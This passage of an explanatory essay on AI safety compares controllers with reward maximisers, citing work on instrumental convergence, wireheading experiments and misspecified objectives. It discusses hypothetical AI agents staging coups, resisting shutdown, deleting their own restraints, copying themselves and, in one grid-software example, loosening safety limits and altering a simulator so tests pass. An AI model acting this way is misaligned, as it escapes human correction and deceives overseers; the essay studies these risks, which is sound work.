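A wider range of tasks does create pressure, first towards models and then towards search. Wentworth's theorem and that of Richens and his co-authors use different assumptions, but in both, an agent needs a model because it must handle many possible tasks. An agent with an accurate model can in principle use it to find a good policy for any well-defined goal without further experience of the world, so adding search becomes much more useful than it would be for a thermostat.

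An agent with a world model is likely to search over plans too, but this has not been proven. Richens and his co-authors cite some evidence that systems trained without an explicit model may develop planning. But training can also store the results of past exploration in a policy that acts without comparing plans, and this may be enough for tasks similar to those in training. Search is most needed when a problem is new, non-convex and impractical to solve by trial and error, as founding a company usually is, though the founder still relies on simple feedback loops to stay upright and keep warm.

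## Would agents built as controllers be safer than reward maximisers?

An agent that can search for new plans may find harmful ones. Slime Mold Time Mold argue that this is far more dangerous in a reward maximiser than in a controller, because a maximiser always seeks more reward. In their example, a postal service puts a machine in charge of its parcels. If the machine is rewarded for every delivery, it has a reason to deliver as many parcels as possible, by any means and under the loosest definitions of "deliver" and "parcel", which they expect to end in the destruction of humanity. A controller that minimises delivery time might still stage a coup to stop people posting parcels, but once nobody is posting any, its error is zero and it can stop.

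A coup would still be harmful, and Slime Mold Time Mold don't claim that controllers are harmless. They point out that Hitler, too, was a cybernetic organism, but they claim that the damage a controller can do is limited. A control system can overreact or swing more and more widely, as the heated room did at a high gain, and they think this can ruin a power station but not the universe.

Slime Mold Time Mold have two further objections to rewards. One is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a program rewarded for designing fast creatures may design very tall ones that pick up speed by falling over. The other is that when a machine infers its reward from human feedback, nobody knows exactly what it has inferred. Both objections apply equally to setpoints. The postal service wanted quick deliveries, but a world without parcels would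 meet the machine's target perfectly. The main argument for controllers is therefore that they can be satisfied.

Slime Mold Time Mold make an exception for controllers that regulate a rate of change. If a greenhouse controller has to double the number of plants every week, 100 plants must become about 450 million billion within a year, or 3,000 for every square metre of land on Earth. But a ban on controlling rates would rule out cruise control, one of their own examples of a reliable controller, because speed is the rate at which a car's position changes. The greenhouse is dangerous because each target is a multiple of the last and more plants need more land. A ban would also fail to cover the parcel machine, which stages a coup even though its target is fixed.

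### Can the parcel machine go to sleep?

A reader of Slime Mold Time Mold objected that the machine might take control of as much matter as possible to make sure nobody could ever send anything like a parcel again. It would then behave much like a maximiser.

A thermostat would not do this, because it responds only to the present error. A parcel machine that worked the same way would stay idle until somebody posted a parcel. It also could not plan a coup, because a coup would reduce delivery times only in the future. A machine that could plan one would have to act on predicted errors, which are rarely exactly zero, so it would almost always have something to correct.

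Suppose that after the coup people still manage to post one parcel a year on average, and each parcel adds 1 to the machine's error. Every barrier the machine builds, such as a guarded depot or a ban on cardboard, halves the number of parcels. If barriers cost the machine nothing, one more always lowers the predicted error, so it never stops building. Now suppose that the effort of building a barrier counts as an error of 0.01. With n barriers, the total for the next year is

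predicted error = (1/2)ⁿ + 0.01n

| Barriers | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted error | 1 | 0.155 | 0.076 | 0.078 | 0.200 |

The machine now stops at six barriers. If it counted the parcels of the next thousand years, but counted the effort of each barrier only once, it would stop at sixteen. A small penalty on effort therefore limits even a very far-sighted machine, at least when each barrier removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. This penalty is an alternative to Heitzig's remedy of capping the probability of success. Neither remedy makes the machine take into account the harm that its barriers do to people who want to send parcels.

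### Idle animals and a frightened father

The reader's objection is a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all pursue power, money and survival because these help with almost any goal. Slime Mold Time Mold answer that humans, dogs, deer, mice and squid do not spend all their spare time gathering power, and that people often watch television instead. In their model, a governor votes for gaining power when it lacks the means to correct its error, and otherwise corrects the error straight away.

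Byrnes replies with the example of Joe, an imaginary father who founds companies for a living and builds robots in his garage to relax. A mob boss credibly threatens to murder Joe's two young children in ten years. Joe will now try to make money to pay for guards, befriend the police chief, learn useful skills and stay alive. He will also protect his goal, so if he hears that Buddhist enlightenment or LSD might make him content with the world as it is, he will avoid both. Joe is as much a "cybernetic agent" as anyone else, and his goal is bounded, since he only wants his two children to survive.

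Joe's case is consistent with the claim that governors seek power when they need it, because he does need it. It shows how easily the need arises once an agent cares about a distant and uncertain event. A more ordinary example is people who save for forty years for a comfortable retirement, which is also a bounded goal. Idle animals are weak evidence about machines that plan this far ahead, because most animals don't. Joe can relax once the ten years are over, whereas the parcel machine's goal has no end date.

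Slime Mold Time Mold says people spend evenings in front of the television because their errors are small. Byrnes attributes this restraint to laziness and to innate social and moral drives that make people want to follow norms and fit in. If he is right, feedback loops alone will not make a machine restrained, and its designers will have to work out which drives to give it.

### Do bounded agents seek power as readily as maximisers?

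Heitzig accepts that power would help agents with many kinds of goal. But in an online discussion he wrote that he had not yet seen a formal argument that non-maximisers would seek it as readily as maximisers. The best-known theorem, by Turner and his colleagues, does not provide one because it covers only optimal policies. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), they proved that optimal policies for random reward functions tend to move towards states with more power.

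Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped this restriction in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their argument counts goals and applies to any agent whose choices can be redirected widely enough by changing its goal, including some satisficers.

Suppose engineers want to switch an agent off. If it lets them, there is one possible outcome. If it stays on, it can choose among three others. Give the agent a random goal, and ask how often that goal leads it to stay on:

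| How the agent chooses | Half of outcomes acceptable | Nine in ten acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Takes its favourite of the four | 75% | 75% |
| Picks at random among acceptable outcomes | 75% | 75% |
| Lets itself be switched off if that is acceptable | at most 50% | at most 10% |

The maximiser in the top row stays on unless its favourite outcome is the one in which it is off. The satisficer in the middle row stays on equally often, because it is equally likely to choose each of the four outcomes, assuming it picks at random when none is acceptable. This is a formal argument of the kind Heitzig asked for. It doesn't extend to the satisficer in the bottom row, which considers the undemanding option first and so resists less often the easier its goal is to meet.

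Slime Mold Time Mold describe an agent like this, a governor that rests at zero error. But whether such an agent accepts being switched off depends on its goal. Parcels pile up while the machine is off, so a machine that predicts this has a reason to stay on. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell making the same point about a bounded goal, fetching one coffee: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

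Counting random goals also has limits as a forecast, because designers don't choose goals at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, in which agents pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, and concludes that the theorems do not establish this version. An agent could prefer staying on to being switched off without pursuing power to that extent.

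*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the thesis has some truth but limited predictive value. In many situations, an agent's options can't be ranked by any relevant notion of power. One option might bring more money and another more allies, and we then can't predict which the agent will choose from the fact that power is useful. The thesis becomes more predictive if agents have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The parcel machine's coup would be such a chance, but most decisions an ordinary delivery system makes don't offer one.

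Some evidence suggests that maximising reward makes agents more likely to seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2023 study in which language models fine-tuned to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. It also warns against simply penalising such actions whenever people notice them. Since power often leads to results that people reward, the penalties could teach a system to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching.

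### Tireless rivals and deleted restraints

Even if a restrained agent is safe, other people may build unrestrained ones. Byrnes gives the example of an AI system told to improve a solar cell. A restrained system runs some simulations, does a few experiments, submits a decent design and stops. An unrestrained one might earn money for more laboratories, steal trade secrets and prevent anyone from switching it off. It may also produce a better solar cell, so Byrnes expects somebody to build it despite the danger. Some may object that no machine would go to such lengths to raise efficiency from 23 to 23.1 per cent. Byrnes replies that an agent can have a lot of something and still want a little more, as he still wants another meal after eating 40,000.

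This objection is a reason not to rely on controllers alone, though it doesn't show that they are unsafe. It applies to every safety measure that makes a system less useful. Heitzig disputes that his agents would be less useful, because a system that maximises a flawed measure tends to do badly at what its owners care about. The owners of a maximiser may, for example, get a cell that scores well in tests but breaks within a year. How often such flaws outweigh the benefits of a maximiser's extra effort is an empirical question, and a competitor may not learn the answer until after the system is running.

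Byrnes doubts that a lazy system would stay lazy, much as Armstrong warned that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser. The system might delete its laziness, or create a copy of itself that isn't lazy, to get slightly better results by its own standards. Byrnes compares this to a person deciding to take a stimulant.

Whether removing a restraint is an improvement by the system's own standards depends on where its designers put the restraint. The parcel machine that counts effort as an error builds six barriers, for a predicted error of 0.076. If it stopped counting effort and built twenty, its error would rise to 0.200 by its current standards. It therefore has a reason to keep the restraint, much as Joe has a reason to avoid losing interest in his children. Suppose its designers had instead added a separate rule against building more than three barriers. Following the rule would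 leave an error of 0.155, which the machine could reduce to 0.076 by deleting the rule.

The problem returns in another form if the machine can copy itself. If it counts only its own effort, it can have a copy build the barriers while using almost no effort itself. The designers would have to define effort to include the work of every machine and person acting on the original's behalf, and this definition could also have gaps.

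### Agents that could reset their needs

A machine can also remove its error by tampering with the measurement instead of changing what is measured. The parcel machine could set its delivery clock to zero, much as a maximiser could jam the thermometer in the heated room. Researchers call this wireheading. A bounded reward seems to weaken the incentive to tamper, because it limits how much the machine can gain.

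Metoyer tested this by rewarding agents for reducing their drive, following Keramati and Gutkin. On a small grid, the agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Each agent had three needs: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Every need started at 0.5 and usually grew a little at each step. The drive was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75, which was also the most reward an agent could get from its needs.

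Agents got extra reward for reaching the goal, and more if they reached it quickly. The shortest route typically took 17 steps, for a reward of 0.98. Some agents also had an action that set all their needs to zero. Their best plan was to use this action once or twice and also solve the task. In the environments that Metoyer checked, this plan gave a total discounted return of at least 1.46, nearly twice the most an agent could get without solving the task.

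The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In another task, with a key, a door and a ball, they succeeded in all 20 runs without the reset action and in none of the 20 with it. The agents that failed the first task earned a reward of about 0.7, less than half of what the best plan would have earned.

Metoyer does not describe these agents as addicted to the button. They mostly failed to learn the task, rather than learning it and then giving it up, and their behaviour as a whole remained close to random. An agent that chose its actions at random would press the button on 14 per cent of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6 to 10 per cent when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 per cent when needs grew faster.

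Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that an agent acting almost at random already presses the button often enough to collect nearly all the reward its needs can bring. Relief comes often and the goal is rarely reached, so the occasional success has little effect on what the agent learns. This is a fault in how the agents learned, because solving the task would have scored higher on the objective than anything they did.

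A small charge for each press put this right:

| Cost per press | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that learned the task | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Share of steps spent pressing | 6.1% | 4.3% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

In a simplified version of the task, a perfect planner would stop using the button if the penalty for each press exceeded about 0.011. At a penalty of 0.01, it would still press once and then walk to the goal, but most of the actual learners kept pressing and failed. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would learn the task at a penalty of 0.1, but all 20 did, so we shouldn't expect to guess the right penalty for a larger system.

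When needs grew fast enough, some agents without the button repeatedly picked up and dropped the key instead of solving the task. This happened in up to 18 of 20 runs. It relieved one need but left the other two near their maximum, so it too earned far less than solving the task. In the second task, agents tried this early in training but nearly always abandoned it.

Metoyer worked alone, with small grids and a single learning algorithm in nearly the same configuration throughout. The experiments show that a limit on reward is not enough to keep a learner at its task, but they do not show that satisfaction signals are generally harmful. Without the button, all 20 runs learned the task with the same signal, compared with 11 of 20 that had only the task reward. The failure was harmless here, since the agents only wandered. But a postal service would soon replace a machine that reset its clock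 instead of delivering parcels, perhaps with one that was harder to satisfy.

### Keeping several needs in balance

Researchers have also asked whether AI systems can hold a target without a shortcut like the one Metoyer's agents had. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) proposed a set of grid worlds to test this. Some contain needs with a target level, where too much is as bad as too little. Others contain goods that are always worth having, but less so as the agent's supply grows, or resources that several agents have to share.

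Such rewards favour balance. Suppose an agent can gather 100 units of two goods in any mixture, and its reward is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. It gets 14.1 for 50 units of each but only 10 for 100 units of one. An agent that concentrates on one good therefore does badly even by its own reward.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) turned these ideas into simpler tests for language models. The model had to use a resource sustainably in one scenario, keep one need near its target in another, and keep several needs near their targets in a third. In the fourth, it had to balance goods with diminishing returns. At every step, the model received its current measurements and reward as text, so it could read that the reward fell when it overshot a target.

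The models often balanced the quantities well at first, but some later pushed a single quantity ever higher, even when that quantity had a target. They still had plenty of room in their context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, so they had not run out of memory. The mistakes also followed patterns, so they were not random. A short test would have missed the problem.

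A simpler explanation than maximisation is that the model may be repeating itself. A language model continues the text it is given, and in a long run most of that text is a record of its own recent actions. After choosing "eat" five times, it may choose "eat" again only because that continues the pattern. We could test between the two explanations by changing what the actions do halfway through, so that "eat" lowers the quantity and "rest" raises it. A maximiser that noticed the change would switch to "rest", while a model that was repeating itself would keep choosing "eat".

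Either way, the models' behaviour was unbounded even though the written objective was bounded. These tests first appeared in 2025, and several generations of language models have followed, so current models may fail at a very different rate. But the tests suggest that a designer cannot turn a language model into a controller just by giving it a setpoint.

### Pursuing a flawed objective harder

The learners discussed so far failed to achieve their objectives. A capable agent may instead achieve a flawed objective exactly as specified. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies when this becomes disastrous, for objectives that depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about.

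Marklund and colleagues begin by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained control system falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. A superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective is dangerous because it is competent enough to rearrange the world to suit that objective, and hardly any arrangement that scores well will have room for people. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two cases.

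They then prove how much information about people's real preferences an objective must contain for its perfect pursuit to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/a) × [v log₂(v/e) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − e))]

Here v is the threshold and e is roughly the value of pursuing the best random objective. The attainability a is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the single easiest outcome if it tried. Attainability matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to rank a long list of fallback options correctly.

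With v = 0.5 and e = 0.01, the bracket comes to 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is much less than the data developers already use. The requirement becomes hopeless only if safe outcomes are far rarer than this. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might contain millions or billions of them. These figures are illustrative.

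The proof also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A machine that learned that people dislike blackouts in Paris would not know whether they dislike them in Rome. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could still be enormous. Whether the result applies therefore depends largely on how far a machine can generalise about what people want.

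The theorem still applies to a bounded objective, and in fact assumes that some outcome gets the highest score. In one of the paper's examples, an agent maintains an electricity grid's software and has to keep the number of outages low while passing regular simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. A controller with a setpoint of zero outages could do the same.

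The damage depends on how hard the agent pursues the objective. Suppose the parcel machine has 10,000 possible plans. Of these, 9,000 change nothing, and 999 make deliveries a day faster, which is worth 1 to the customers. The last plan abolishes the post. This cuts the recorded delay by two days, to zero, and costs the customers 100. Let the machine choose each plan with a probability proportional to e^(λ × days saved), where λ is the optimisation pressure:

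| Pressure λ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average days saved | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.96 |
| Average value to customers | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.12 | −0.69 | −11.5 | −95.6 |

Light pressure helps the customers, but heavier pressure hurts them, although the machine's own measure improves at every step. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of the first effect, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, however little information the designer can convey, some objective and some level of pressure do better than acting in ignorance, but the proof doesn't specify that level.

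Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find it in advance. They draw on work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, who treat the measure as the sum of the real goal and an error. The effect of strong pressure seems to depend on which of the two produces more extreme values. If the real goal does, the highest-scoring options are mostly good, and optimisation remains useful. If the error does, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and more pressure doesn't help. It does harm if large errors tend to accompany bad outcomes, as they do when the machine abolishes the post.

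A designer can tell which case applies only if she knows how the error behaves at its extremes. That requires a formula for the real goal, and if she had one, she would not need the flawed measure. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complex and a measure of them can go wrong in many ways. They recommend limiting optimisation itself, either by stopping training early or by restricting the size of the model. Their sources prove the results only for particular families of probability distributions, so the argument shows at most that the harmful case is a plausible default.

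A setpoint can also limit the pressure, but how well it protects depends on where the designer puts it. Suppose the parcel machine picks at random among the plans that meet its target. If the target is to save exactly one day, the machine always picks one of the 999 good plans, for a value of 1. If the target is to save at least one day, abolishing the post also qualifies, but the machine picks it only once in a thousand times, so the average value is 0.90. Both targets do better than any level of pressure in the table. But if the target is a delay of zero, as in Slime Mold Time Mold's example, only abolishing the post meets it, and the value is −100.
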